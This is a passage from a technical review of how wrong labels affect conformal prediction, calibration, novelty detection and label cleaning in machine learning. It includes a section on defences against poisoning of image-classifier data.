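Sesia and colleagues had already proposed a correction that works for any noise matrix (the table of flip rates), as long as the matrix is known and invertible and errors depend only on the true class. Their method inverts a closely related matrix that gives the probability of each true class given the recorded one. They use the inverse to estimate Δ from the noisy calibration data at each possible threshold, then choose the threshold that brings coverage back to the target. In simulations with four classes, standard sets stayed too large no matter how many calibration examples they added, while the corrected sets shrank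 as the calibration set grew.

If the matrix is unknown, Sesia and colleagues estimate it from a small set of clean labels by comparing how a classifier's answers match the clean labels with how they match the noisy ones. Calibrating on the clean labels alone is also possible, but there may be too few to set a reliable threshold for every class.

The difficulty with many classes comes from the safety margin. The coverage estimate has sampling error, so a developer who wants a guarantee must aim above the target. For ImageNet with 20% noise, the margin of Sesia and colleagues is 46.6 percentage points. Aiming for 136.6% coverage is impossible, so the method returns all 1,000 classes. Penso and colleagues derived a margin that does not depend on the number of classes:

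margin = √(log(4/δ) / (2nh²)), where h = (1 − ε) / (1 + ε)

Here δ is the chance of drawing a calibration set for which the guarantee fails, whereas the guarantee of Sesia and colleagues averages over all possible calibration sets. With 25,000 calibration images, 20% noise and δ = 0.001, the margin is only 1.9 percentage points, but this applies only to uniform noise. Penso and colleagues acknowledge that for a general noise matrix, no known margin is effective with many classes. They also found that coverage was close to 90% with no margin, so the margins are probably much larger than necessary.

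All these corrections can do harm if the errors are systematic. Suppose a developer believes the errors are random, but uses the predictor that has learned the 8% of wrong labels. With many classes and small sets, random wrong labels would almost never fall in the sets, so the sets would cover the truth more often than required. The correction therefore lowers the target for recorded labels from 90% to about 0.92 × 90% = 82.8%. If the sets still contain all the wrong labels, there is no excess coverage to remove, and coverage of the truth falls from 82% to 74.8%.

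### Labels that arrive one at a time

In some applications, the label arrives soon after the prediction, as when a shop forecasts tomorrow's sales. Online conformal prediction uses each new label to adjust the threshold:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (miss − α)

Here "miss" is 1 if the set left out the label and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a hit lowers it by 0.005, so the threshold is stable when there are nine hits for every miss. The method works even if the data change over time, but it again counts hits and misses by the recorded label.

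Xi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction*, studied the effect of uniform noise on this method. Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*, had shown that the sets remain conservative if noisy labels tend to have higher scores than true ones. Xi and colleagues dropped that assumption and found that, in the long run, true coverage exceeds the target by about:

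ε / (1 − ε) × (1 − α − average set size / number of classes)

The excess is positive unless the average set contains more than a fraction 1 − α of all classes, which happens only with very poor classifiers. With 5% noise and a 90% target on ImageNet, one version of the method produced sets of 31.15 classes on average. The formula gives an excess of 4.6 percentage points, and the measured excess was 4.5.

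The correction subtracts the average effect of random labels from each update. With 15% noise on ImageNet, it reduced the gap between actual and target coverage from 8.4 percentage points to 0.2, and the average set size from 171.2 classes to 13.1. The correction assumes that the noise is uniform and its rate is known. If the wrong labels match the predictor's errors, each one counts as covered and lowers the threshold, so the problem never shows up in the feedback.

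### Poisoned data

An attacker may be able to move the threshold by changing a few calibration examples, or alter the scores by changing training examples. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) presents a method that limits how much such changes can affect any one prediction set. It assumes that the attacker can add, delete or relabel at most a fixed number of examples. Changing an input counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition.

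Their method divides the data so that each change has a limited effect:

1. Split the training data into separate parts and train a classifier on each. The part an example goes to depends only on the example itself (for a picture, the sum of its pixel values), so adding or deleting one example does not move the others.
2. Score each class by the share of classifiers that vote for it, passed through a softmax function.
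3. Split the calibration data into parts in the same way, and use each part to compute its own threshold and prediction set.
4. Include a class in the final set only if enough of these separate sets contain it.

The required number of sets comes from the binomial distribution and preserves the usual coverage guarantee on clean data. With 22 calibration parts and a 90% target, a class must appear in at least 18 of the 22 sets. Each poisoned calibration example can affect only one part, so a class that appears in all 22 sets stays in the final set despite four poisoned examples. If a class appears in only two sets, 15 poisoned examples are not enough to add it to the final set, because they can raise its count to at most 17.

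Scholten and Günnemann tested this on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 calibration images. They measured the share of final sets from which no attack within the limit could remove a class.

| Data the attacker can change | Poisoned examples | Sets that cannot lose a class | Average set size without poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration** | Up to 4 | Over 93% | 0.94 |
| **Training** | Up to 4 | Over 34% | 3.18 |
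| **Both** | Up to 3 in each | Over 31% | 3.41 |

Protection against calibration poisoning has very little downside here. Protection against training poisoning is weaker and makes the sets larger, because each of the 100 classifiers learns from only about 1% of the training data. Scholten and Günnemann note that accuracy drops more on harder datasets.

These guarantees compare the prediction set from poisoned data with the one that unpoisoned data would have produced, but they do not ensure that either contains the true label. If the set from unpoisoned data is {dog} for a hairless cat, the guarantee means that an attacker cannot remove "dog". It may also mean that an attacker cannot add "cat", in which case it preserves the error.

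Even so, combining the results gives a limit on how much an attack could reduce coverage. With 22 calibration parts, the sets covered 90.2% of the test labels before poisoning, and fewer than 7% of sets could lose a class to four poisoned examples. Coverage after such an attack would therefore be at least 83%, if the test labels are true. For the attack on both datasets, the same calculation gives a minimum of only about 23%, since up to 69% of the sets could lose a class.

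The limits on poisoned examples are also small compared with the number of errors ordinary corruption can cause. If 90% of the labels were wrong in a group making up 5% of inputs, about 45 of the 1,000 calibration labels and 2,250 of 50,000 training labels would be wrong. Such errors would affect many of the parts at once, so the classifiers trained on different parts could all learn the same mistake, as ensemble members do.

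## Experiments with wrong labels in the training data

Unlike wrong calibration labels, which only move a threshold, wrong training labels can change the model's predictions. The damage depends partly on when training stops, because neural networks usually learn the common pattern in their data before they learn the individual wrong labels.

### Learning the pattern before the exceptions

*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) describes two stages of training. A network first learns to predict the true label even for training images whose recorded label is wrong (early learning), then learns to reproduce the wrong labels as well (memorisation). The paper finds the same two stages in a simple linear classifier and explains them by which examples most influence each update.

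With log loss and two classes, each example pulls the network's output towards its recorded label with a strength of 1 minus the probability the network gives that label. If 20 of 100 similar cat pictures are labelled "dog" and the network initially gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, the correct labels pull with a total strength of 80 × 0.5 = 40 and the wrong ones with 20 × 0.5 = 10, so the output moves towards "cat". When the probability of "cat" reaches 0.8, the two totals balance at 16 each. Each wrong label then pulls four times as hard as each correct one, and the network can reduce its loss further only by using details that distinguish the 20 mislabelled pictures from the rest.

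The same wrong labels can make a network underconfident or overconfident, depending on when training stops. If it stops at the balance point, the network is underconfident by 20 points on new cats, as in the earlier example of random flips. Suppose instead that training continues until the network has memorised every label, and that the network then gives each new cat the label of the most similar training picture with a confidence of nearly 1. It is right about 80% of the time, so it is overconfident by about 20 points.

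The usual precaution is early stopping, which means ending training before memorisation sets in. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019) proves that, under its assumptions, a large network that stops early stays close to its starting weights and fits the correct labels while mostly ignoring the wrong ones. But networks don't always learn the correct labels first. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trained networks on arithmetic problems, using the whole dataset for every update instead of small batches, and the networks fitted the wrong labels before the correct ones. A small network for handwritten digits did the same. The kind of error also matters. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues cite a benchmark in which networks memorised human annotation errors more readily than synthetic class-dependent errors when both occurred at the same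 rate.

### Confidence during and after memorisation

There is good evidence that networks are underconfident in the first stage. In *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, Olmin and Lindsten (2021) trained a small network with early stopping on points arranged in two circles. Flipping 20% of the training labels lowered accuracy on clean test data only from 99.2% to 98.4%, but the network became visibly less certain. *ProSelfLC* (2022) found the same underconfidence in two larger networks trained on CIFAR-100. Their accuracy was far above their confidence until they began to fit the wrong labels.

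The evidence for overconfidence in the second stage is more mixed. By the end of training, the networks in *ProSelfLC* were overconfident on the mislabelled training images and underconfident on the correctly labelled ones, but on test images overconfidence and underconfidence were close to balanced. The overconfidence in the cat example came from assuming that a new picture inherits the label of a single training picture. A real network combines information from many pictures, and its overconfidence and underconfidence can partly cancel.

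In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) measured calibration at several levels of label noise. Their model, Laya, reads a message and chooses one of the listed options, such as the department that should handle a support request. A language model wrote the 2,818 training examples and the 1,065 test examples. Khan and Misri replaced some of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. Uniform noise replaced a label with any other option, while confusable noise always replaced it with the option that models trained on the original labels most often confused with the right one.

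| Wrong training labels | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None added** | 86.9% | 93.5% | 0.070 |
| **10% uniform** | 86.7% | 82.1% | 0.064 |
| **20% uniform** | 83.5% | 71.2% | 0.131 |
| **40% uniform** | 78.1% | 53.8% | 0.244 |
| **20% confusable** | 79.4% | 72.2% | 0.089 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is almost the same with no added noise and with 10% uniform label noise, but the model is overconfident in the first case and underconfident in the second. ECE does not show this change because it ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy.

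At a noise rate of 20%, both kinds of noise lowered average confidence to about 72%. Confusable noise lowered accuracy by 7.4 points and uniform noise by only 3.4, yet confusable noise gave the better ECE because accuracy had fallen closer to the reduced confidence. Choosing between these two models by ECE would therefore mean choosing the less accurate one.

These figures come from one training run at each noise level. The software set the model's temperature using a held-back part of the corrupted training data, which could by itself have lowered the confidence. The model trained for only four passes through the data, so the results provide little evidence about memorisation. Longer training worsened calibration in a separate test on small subsets without added noise. Training on 143 examples for 54 passes instead of 4 raised the ECE from 0.067 to 0.206. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points, but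 this gain is uncertain.

Khan and Misri also found that the correct answers that became wrong were mostly those about which the original model had been least confident, so many of the new errors were on inputs that were already hard. This is more favourable for error detection than the mislabelled 5% group described earlier, but neither kind of added noise targeted a recognisable group within a class.

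### Losses designed for noisy labels

Replacing log loss with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels might seem to avoid these problems. A common choice is mean absolute error. If the true probability of label 1 is p and the network outputs s, the average loss is:

2 × [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s]

This loss is linear in s, so it is lowest at one end of the range. For p = 0.7, an output of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.84 and an output of 1 gives 0.60. The network that minimizes the loss therefore has a confidence of 1 on every input, although 30% of its answers are wrong. Because its confidence never varies, its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones is 0.5.

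Olmin and Lindsten proved that no loss in the same family as mean absolute error can guarantee calibration. They also tested whether mean absolute error stops networks from memorising wrong labels, using handwritten digits with up to 50% of the labels wrong. Networks trained with log loss fitted nearly all the recorded labels within 500 passes through the data, and their accuracy on clean test images fell. Networks trained with mean absolute error from random weights kept a high test accuracy. But when training started from the weights that log loss had produced, mean absolute error did not prevent overfitting, and it reached a lower training loss than it had from random weights. The networks that started from random weights had apparently avoided fitting the wrong labels because training got stuck, not because ignoring those labels gave the lowest loss.

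### Human label errors and novelty detection

The largest of these experiments tested novelty detection. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used three versions of CIFAR-10N, the crowd-sourced labels introduced earlier, with 9%, 17% and 40% of labels wrong. They also used CIFAR-100N, where 40% of labels are wrong with 100 classes and 26% with 20 broader classes, and clothing photographs from shopping websites with 38% of labels wrong.

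For each of these six sets of labels, they made two synthetic versions with the same share of errors, one with uniform noise and one with class-dependent noise that had the same noise matrix as the human errors. With four clean sets, this gave 22 sets of training labels. They trained three types of network on each set (a convolutional network, a transformer and a network built from simpler layers), with three random seeds. They saved each network at its best accuracy on clean validation labels and again at the end of training, which gave 3 × 22 × 3 × 2 = 396 classifiers.

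They then applied 20 novelty detectors to every classifier, using seven collections of unfamiliar images, including house numbers, satellite photographs and food. When only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the median AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images fell by more than 5 points.

The table gives this AUROC for five detectors, each with its best classifier. The nearest-neighbour score measures how far an image's internal features are from those of similar training images. GRAM compares correlations among features at several depths in the network with the range seen in training.

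| Detector | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 9% human errors | CIFAR-10, 40% human errors | CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 40% human errors | CIFAR-100, 40% uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximum softmax** | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| **Maximum logit** | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| **Nearest neighbour** | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
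| **Mahalanobis** | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| **GRAM** | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

A developer would not know in advance which classifier suits a detector best, so they would typically get worse results than the best pairing gives. GRAM worked well with the convolutional network, but with the other two types of classifier it often did worse than guessing.

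### Familiar mistakes look like novel inputs

To explain the decline, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared novel images separately with the familiar images that a classifier got right and those it got wrong. The overall AUROC is an average of the two results:

AUROC (familiar vs novel) = accuracy × AUROC (right vs novel) + (1 − accuracy) × AUROC (wrong vs novel)

For the maximum softmax probability, the median AUROC for separating misclassified familiar images from images outside the training distribution (novel images) was about 0.5. On average, mistakes on familiar images scored no higher than novel images. Suppose the AUROC for correctly classified familiar images against novel images is 0.95. If accuracy is 95%, the overall AUROC is 0.93. If wrong labels lower accuracy to 70%, the overall AUROC falls to 0.815, even though the distribution of scores for each kind of image is unchanged.

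For all 20 detectors, the AUROC for separating misclassified images from novel ones had little or no correlation with the classifier's accuracy. The median AUROC was at least 0.6 for only four detectors, all of which use internal features, and at most 0.55 for the other 16.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues treat it as a weakness when a detector fails to separate misclassified familiar images from novel ones, which is reasonable if the aim is to find novelty. To catch errors, though, a detector should give the misclassified images low scores too, and one that separates them well from novel images does so by accepting them. The detectors that best withstand label noise when finding novelty may therefore be poor choices for catching errors. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues raise this possibility when they ask whether anyone really wants a detector to leave such mistakes unflagged.

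### Why feature distances did better

Feature-distance methods depend less on the predicted class than softmax scores do. If a network classifies a cat as a dog, the picture may still resemble many training pictures, in which case the nearest-neighbour score will be high whatever class the network predicts. Methods that combine several layers, such as GRAM, depend even less on the final prediction. On the clothing photographs, a multi-layer Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of at least 0.95 with clean labels and with every kind of noise, while the softmax score fell from 0.78 to 0.66 with the real wrong labels.

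*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) uses a similar idea to find mislabelled training examples. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of a network trained on the noisy labels and flags examples that lie far from others with the same label. The paper's premise is that these features still separate the true classes even when the network's predictions are unreliable. That is plausible if errors are scattered. But if every hairless cat is labelled "dog", training favours features that place hairless cats among dogs, so the wrong labels would look normal when judged by distance.

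Some feature-distance methods use labels to compute statistics for each class. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues computed these statistics from either the large, noisy training set or the small, clean validation set and compared the results. The Mahalanobis methods did better with the noisy set, even when over 30% of its labels were wrong, because the extra examples mattered more than the errors. GRAM did slightly better with the clean set.

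### Why uniform noise was the hardest

At a given noise rate, all three kinds of noise led to similar accuracy, but uniform noise generally harmed novelty detection the most. When errors are equally likely everywhere, a network cannot learn to lower its confidence only on certain images, so its confidence falls on all familiar images and moves closer to its confidence on novel ones. Human errors are concentrated in certain classes and kinds of image, so the network can stay confident on the rest. However, uniform noise did not harm GRAM the most on CIFAR-100, and the softmax score did worst with the real errors on the clothing photographs.

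Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend uniform label noise as a worst-case test for novelty detectors. It would be a bad worst-case test for error detectors, because concentrated errors like those in the 5% group are harder for them.

Khan and Misri's results seem to conflict with the finding that different kinds of noise led to similar accuracy. The likely reason is that their confusable noise gives all the mislabeled examples in a class the same wrong label, while human errors usually spread over several. At a 40% noise rate, that wrong label appears on 40% of the class's examples and the right one on 60%. In their test at this rate, a simple classifier based on word and character counts lost 35.1 points of accuracy with confusable noise, compared with 19.5 with uniform noise.

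Some evidence suggests that real errors can be this concentrated. In the study, a second language model's answers differed from 3.5% of the test labels, and about half of the differing answers on multiple-choice questions matched the option that the confusable noise would have used.

### Early stopping and pretraining

Stopping training early improved novelty detection for almost all of the 20 methods. But with early stopping, novelty detection sometimes fell further for the same loss of accuracy from noisy labels, most of all with temperature scaling. Fitting the temperature to clean validation labels made the softmax score worse at detecting novelty than it was without temperature scaling.

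Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also trained networks pretrained on ImageNet to recognise bird species or aircraft models. The novel images showed species and models left out of training, which are much harder to tell from familiar ones than house numbers are. As the share of uniformly wrong labels rose, the AUROC for separating familiar from novel images moved towards 0.5, as did the AUROC for separating misclassified familiar images from novel ones. Pretraining on good labels did not solve the problem, although this test used only synthetic noise.

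### A method that cleans the features

Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025), in *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, responded with a training method called NOODLE. They argue that existing corrections for label noise repair the output probabilities but leave the features distorted, and that combining such corrections with a novelty detector is therefore not enough. Their method does the following:

1. Train with a loss corrected for label noise, for instance by using an estimated noise matrix.
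2. For each batch of training images, collect the features in a matrix H and find the K main directions in which they vary, where K is usually the number of classes.
3. Split H into the part that lies along those directions and a remainder.
4. Add a penalty proportional to the total size of the remainders, so that most images fit the K directions closely and only a few have a large remainder.
5. At test time, flag an image if its features are too far from those of its near neighbours in the training set.

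Training on correct labels tends to produce one cluster of features per class, which takes about K directions to describe, and the split relies on this. Wrong labels blur the clusters, and the penalty is meant to restore them.

Al Azad and Ibrahim tested NOODLE on CIFAR-10 with 10%, 30% and 50% uniform label noise, and on human labels from CIFAR-10N, CIFAR-100N and a set of animal pictures. They report that it significantly outperformed existing novelty detectors, especially with heavy noise. However, NOODLE is designed for accurate classification and novelty detection, and the outlier exposure results showed that tighter clusters do not necessarily help detect errors on familiar inputs. Its penalty also uses no labels, so it doesn't check whether a compact cluster is labeled correctly.

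### Ensembles trained on noisy data

There is less evidence on ensembles. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Pan, Yuan, Zhou and Yao that trained deep ensembles and dropout networks on data with uniform label noise. Novelty detection became significantly worse as the noise increased, so averaging over several models did not prevent the decline. Uniform noise is an easier test for ensembles than the shared errors discussed earlier, because it gives the members no consistent wrong answer to learn.

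Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification*, tested Bayesian and dropout networks on every combination of clean and noisy training and test images, taking 100 predictions per image. The noise was in the images, not the labels. When the networks were trained on clean images, noise in the test images cut accuracy by almost 60% on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of plant leaves. Returning sets of about two classes for uncertain images recovered some of the loss. When trained on noisy images, the Bayesian networks did almost equally well on clean and noisy test images.

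Training on noisy pictures helped because the labels were still correct, so the networks could learn to recognise a cat through the noise. It also made noisy pictures familiar inputs. Training on wrong labels does not help in this way, and nothing visible in a test image shows that similar training images were mislabelled.

### From novelty to individual errors

Every AUROC that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report measures how well a score separates novel images from familiar ones, so none directly measures how well it separates right from wrong answers on familiar images after training on human labelling errors. CIFAR-10N would allow such a test, since its images also have their original labels. One could train a network on the human labels, rank the test images by confidence and count errors against the original labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) uses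 CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. These labels could help distinguish a network's clear mistakes from its answers on images that people also disagree about.

Work on calibration leaves a similar gap. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) measured ECE with the CIFAR-10N labels, but its predictor had not been trained on them. *ProSelfLC* trained on wrong labels, as did Khan and Misri, but both added the errors artificially.

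*Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) comes closer to error detection by estimating how likely each prediction is to be a mistake. It uses the noisy dataset and a model of the noise to find plausible sets of true labels and the classifiers that training on them could have produced. A prediction that is wrong in many of these plausible cases gets a high "ambiguity" score. The score is reliable only if the noise model is accurate, and a noise model with one error rate per class would miss a group such as the hairless cats.

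Even the benefit of early stopping may be hard to reproduce in practice. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used 1,000 clean validation images to decide when to stop training on CIFAR, and a developer may not have such images.

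## Experiments with wrong validation labels and with trusted labels

Developers usually take their validation labels from the same source as their training labels. Errors in that source then affect how developers calibrate a model, which model they choose and whether they notice a problem.

### Fitting a temperature to wrong labels

Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant T, is a standard way to recalibrate a trained network. Guo and colleagues choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out labels. This doesn't change which output is largest, so the predicted class stays the same. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 0.165 to 0.013. Matrix scaling, which fits a weight for every pair of classes, raised the ECE to 0.255 because it had far too many weights for 5,000 validation images.

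Wrong labels lead to the wrong T. Suppose a two-class network reports 0.99 confidence on every input and is right 90% of the time. At temperature T, its confidence is

1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

where z is the gap between the two raw outputs, here 4.6. The log loss is lowest when confidence equals the share of predictions that match the labels. With correct labels, that share is 0.90 and T is 2.1. If 20% of the labels have flipped at random, only 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of predictions match, so T rises to 4.4 and confidence falls to 0.74. The network was overconfident by 9 points and is now underconfident by 16.

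Penso found the same effect on three sets of medical images, using networks trained on correct labels. As the share of wrong validation labels grew from 0 to 40%, the fitted temperature rose roughly linearly. The table shows adaptive ECE, which uses groups of equal size, for a 50-layer network with 20% of the validation labels wrong.

| Dataset | Before calibration | Fitted to correct labels | Fitted to noisy labels | Noisy labels with correction |
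|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chest X-rays** | 0.046 | 0.016 | 0.118 | 0.015 |
| **Skin lesions** | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.188 | 0.030 |
| **Colon tissue** | 0.115 | 0.022 | 0.130 | 0.024 |

On all three datasets, fitting the temperature to noisy labels made calibration worse than leaving the network alone.

### Noisy temperature scaling

The last column of the table shows Penso's correction, noisy temperature scaling. Wrong labels change the measured accuracy of a group of predictions but not the network's confidence in them. To repair the calibration, a developer therefore needs only the average accuracy of each group and does not have to know which labels are wrong. The method works as follows:

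1. Sort the validation examples by confidence and divide them into groups of equal size.
2. In each group, count how often each answer occurs with each recorded label.
3. Multiply this table of counts by the inverse of the noise matrix, which estimates how often each answer occurs with each true label.
4. Add up the cases where the answer and the true label agree. Their share is the group's estimated accuracy.
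5. Choose the T that brings average confidence closest to estimated accuracy across the groups.

The table shows the average result for a group of 1,000 pictures labeled by the annotators described earlier, who record 20% of cats as dogs and 2% of dogs as cats.

| Network's answer | Recorded "cat" | Recorded "dog" | Estimated true cats | Estimated true dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cat** | 361 | 139 | 450 | 50 |
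| **Dog** | 49 | 451 | 50 | 450 |

If c of the 500 pictures in the first row are cats, the expected number recorded as cats is 0.8c + 0.02(500 − c). Setting this equal to 361 gives c = 351 / 0.78 = 450. The same calculation for the second row gives 50 cats and 450 dogs. The network's answers match 361 + 451 = 812 of the recorded labels, but an estimated 900 are right. If its average confidence in the group is 0.95, T should close a gap of 5 points rather than the 14 calculated from the recorded labels.

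With k classes and uniform noise that replaces a share ε of labels with a different class, the calculation reduces to:

estimated accuracy = (recorded accuracy − ε/(k − 1)) / (1 − ε − ε/(k − 1))

The correction also needs enough examples in each group for chance variation to average out. Penso found that results became more stable as the validation set grew.

In a harder test, Penso put the same noise in the training labels and estimated the noise matrix from them, without any trusted labels. On the colon images, 20% noise lowered accuracy only from 85.3% to 84.5%, but ordinary temperature scaling gave an adaptive ECE of 0.123, compared with 0.026 for the corrected version and 0.017 with correct validation labels.

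Correction with the estimated matrix worked poorly on the full chest X-ray dataset, where over 60% of the images show no disease. With 5% noise, it gave an adaptive ECE of 0.128, worse than the 0.059 from ordinary temperature scaling on the same labels. Correction with the true matrix gave 0.043. Penso concludes that no method can currently estimate the matrix reliably when classes are this unbalanced, which is a serious limitation in medicine, where most cases are often normal.

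### One temperature for every input

The correction can do harm when label errors are concentrated in one group. The earlier predictor wrongly answers 0 for a group making up 5% of inputs, with 0.90 confidence there and 0.95 elsewhere. A developer who treats the wrong labels, 4.5% of the total, as random flips would estimate the group's accuracy as (0.90 − 0.045) / 0.91 = 94%, when it is actually zero. The estimate for the other inputs would be 99%. Because both estimates are higher than the predictor's confidence, the developer would set T below 1, making the predictor more confident in all its answers.

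Even an unlimited supply of correct validation labels would help only slightly. Log loss on the true labels is lowest at T = 1.23, which lowers confidence from 0.90 to 0.86 in the group and from 0.95 to 0.92 elsewhere. The predictor remains badly overconfident in the group and becomes underconfident on the inputs where it was well calibrated.

### Giving less weight to suspicious labels

A developer who cannot estimate the noise matrix might give less weight to labels that look wrong. *LWCAL* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) does this for tabular data, such as patient records with one row per patient. It starts from isotonic regression, which maps each raw probability to a calibrated one using a curve that never falls as the raw probability rises. It weights each calibration example by its log loss, giving high-loss examples a low weight, but never less than 0.05.

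They trained random forests (averages of many decision trees) on nine two-class datasets with 150 to 2,200 rows each. They flipped 10% to 40% of the training and calibration labels but left the test labels correct. The table gives the average ECE.

| Wrong labels | No calibration | Ordinary isotonic regression | Loss-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 0.158 | 0.085 | 0.053 |
| **20%** | 0.197 | 0.151 | 0.074 |
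| **30%** | 0.212 | 0.188 | 0.127 |
| **40%** | 0.185 | 0.166 | 0.198 |

Averaged over four noise rates, the ECE was 0.188 without calibration, 0.113 with loss weighting and 0.057 with isotonic regression on correct calibration labels. Loss weighting achieved more than half of the improvement achieved with correct labels, but at 40% noise loss weighting was worse than no calibration.

The benefit of loss weighting also depended on the kind of noise. Loss weighting cut the ECE from 0.191 to 0.080 when both classes had the same flip rate, but only from 0.185 to 0.146 when positive labels flipped more often than negative ones, as happens when annotators overlook cases of a disease.

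Loss weighting gives a record less weight whenever its label differs from the classifier's prediction. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a high loss can also come from a correct label on a hard example. In the 5% group, the classifier gives label 0 a probability of 0.9, so a wrongly labelled record has a loss of 0.11 and a correctly labelled one has a loss of 2.30. The method would therefore give the lowest weights to the 10% of the group's records that are labelled correctly. The experiments could not reveal this problem, because the label flips depended at most on the class.

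Liu and colleagues suggest tracking the share of recorded labels that differ from the classifier's predictions. They advise using the calibrated probabilities when this share is below 29% and auditing the labels when it reaches 41%. This is sensible for scattered errors, but the share would be only about 5% for the predictor in the example, so the check would give no warning.

### When annotators disagree

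Random flips make the fitted temperature too high, but majority votes can make it too low. Suppose that 60 of 100 people give a picture one label and 40 give it another. If the dataset keeps only the majority label, a network that predicts this label gets a lower log loss by raising its confidence toward 1. If the dataset instead kept the label of one randomly chosen person for each such picture, a confidence of 0.6 would give the lowest average log loss.

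Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared a temperature fitted to single labels with one fitted to the spread of human labels. The data were pictures from CIFAR-10H, which have many human labels each, and sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, which have 100 judgements each on whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Dogah tested how closely the network's probabilities matched the spread of human labels under each temperature, using the Brier score. This is the squared gap between the predicted probability and the share of people choosing each class, added up over the classes. If a network gives 0.9 and 0.1 when people split 60 to 40, the score is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18.

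The temperature fitted to the spread of labels did better than the ordinary temperature in all nine combinations of network and dataset. It was about 1.3 times as high for pictures and 2.2 to 3.5 times as high for sentence pairs. The average difference in Brier score was 0.003 for pictures and 0.079 for sentence pairs.

Some of the difference for sentences probably comes from the examples used to fit the temperatures rather than from the kind of label. Dogah fitted the ordinary temperature to separate validation examples and the second temperature to half of the test set, and ChaosNLI contains unusually ambiguous examples. On one part of ChaosNLI, the second temperature also improved the smallest network's ECE measured against majority labels, from 0.241 to 0.041, as would be expected if the test examples were harder than the validation ones. On the other part, the same network's Brier score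 improved from 0.184 to 0.140 while its ECE against majority labels worsened from 0.091 to 0.130, which is better evidence that the kind of label matters.

### How noisy validation can reverse a ranking

Wrong validation labels can also favour the worse of two models, as in the earlier example of the 5% group. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021) showed this on CIFAR-10 in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*. They corrupted 40% of the labels in both the training and validation sets, with errors that depended on the image, and trained two classifiers. The first used co-teaching, in which two networks learn together and pick out likely clean examples for each other. The second started from a network pretrained on unlabelled images, and they deliberately gave it weaker safeguards against overfitting.

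| Validation labels | Co-teaching | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| **40% wrong** | 45.9% | 46.5% |
| **After rechecking 10%** | 49.97% | 49.90% |
| **After rechecking 20%** | 55.9% | 55.3% |
| **All correct** | 69.9% | 65.8% |

The pretrained classifier was 0.6 points more accurate on the noisy labels but 4.2 points less accurate on the correct labels. The earlier theorem that noisy accuracy identifies the best classifier does not apply here, because it assumes that label errors depend only on the class.

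An invented example shows how such a reversal can happen. Out of 100 pictures, 40 have wrong labels. Models A and B are each right on 42 of the 60 correctly labelled pictures. On the mislabelled pictures, A is right on 28 and repeats the wrong label on four, while B is right on 24 and repeats the wrong label on five. A is therefore right on 70 pictures and B on 66, but A matches 46 recorded labels and B matches 47. B scores higher on the recorded labels because repeating a wrong label counts as correct and giving the right answer for a mislabelled picture counts as an error.

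After 10% of the validation labels were rechecked, the better classifier led by only 0.07 points, which is within the variation between runs. After 20%, it led by 0.6 points. Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning the evaluation labels to an acceptable standard before working on the training labels. Without usable evaluation labels, a developer cannot tell whether any other repair has worked.

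### Choosing which labels to recheck

The rechecked labels in that experiment were not a random sample. Bernhardt and colleagues use a procedure called active label cleaning, which ranks examples by:

priority = −log(probability of the recorded label) − entropy of the prediction

The first term is large when the network gives the recorded label a low probability. The second lowers the priority of ambiguous pictures, which may need many new labels before a majority forms. If the network assigns a picture a probability of 0.95 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog", the picture's priority is 2.80 if the recorded label is "dog" and −0.15 if it is "cat". A picture at 0.5 for each class has a priority of zero. Annotators relabel the highest-priority picture until one label has a majority, then move to the next. The developer can retrain the network along the way.

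In the ranking experiment, 87% of the first tenth of pictures that the method selected had wrong labels, compared with an expected 40% for random selection. The researchers also tested the method on about 26,700 chest X-rays, roughly 13% of which had wrong labels. An ordinary network reached 90% correct labels with a third of the relabelling that random selection needed.

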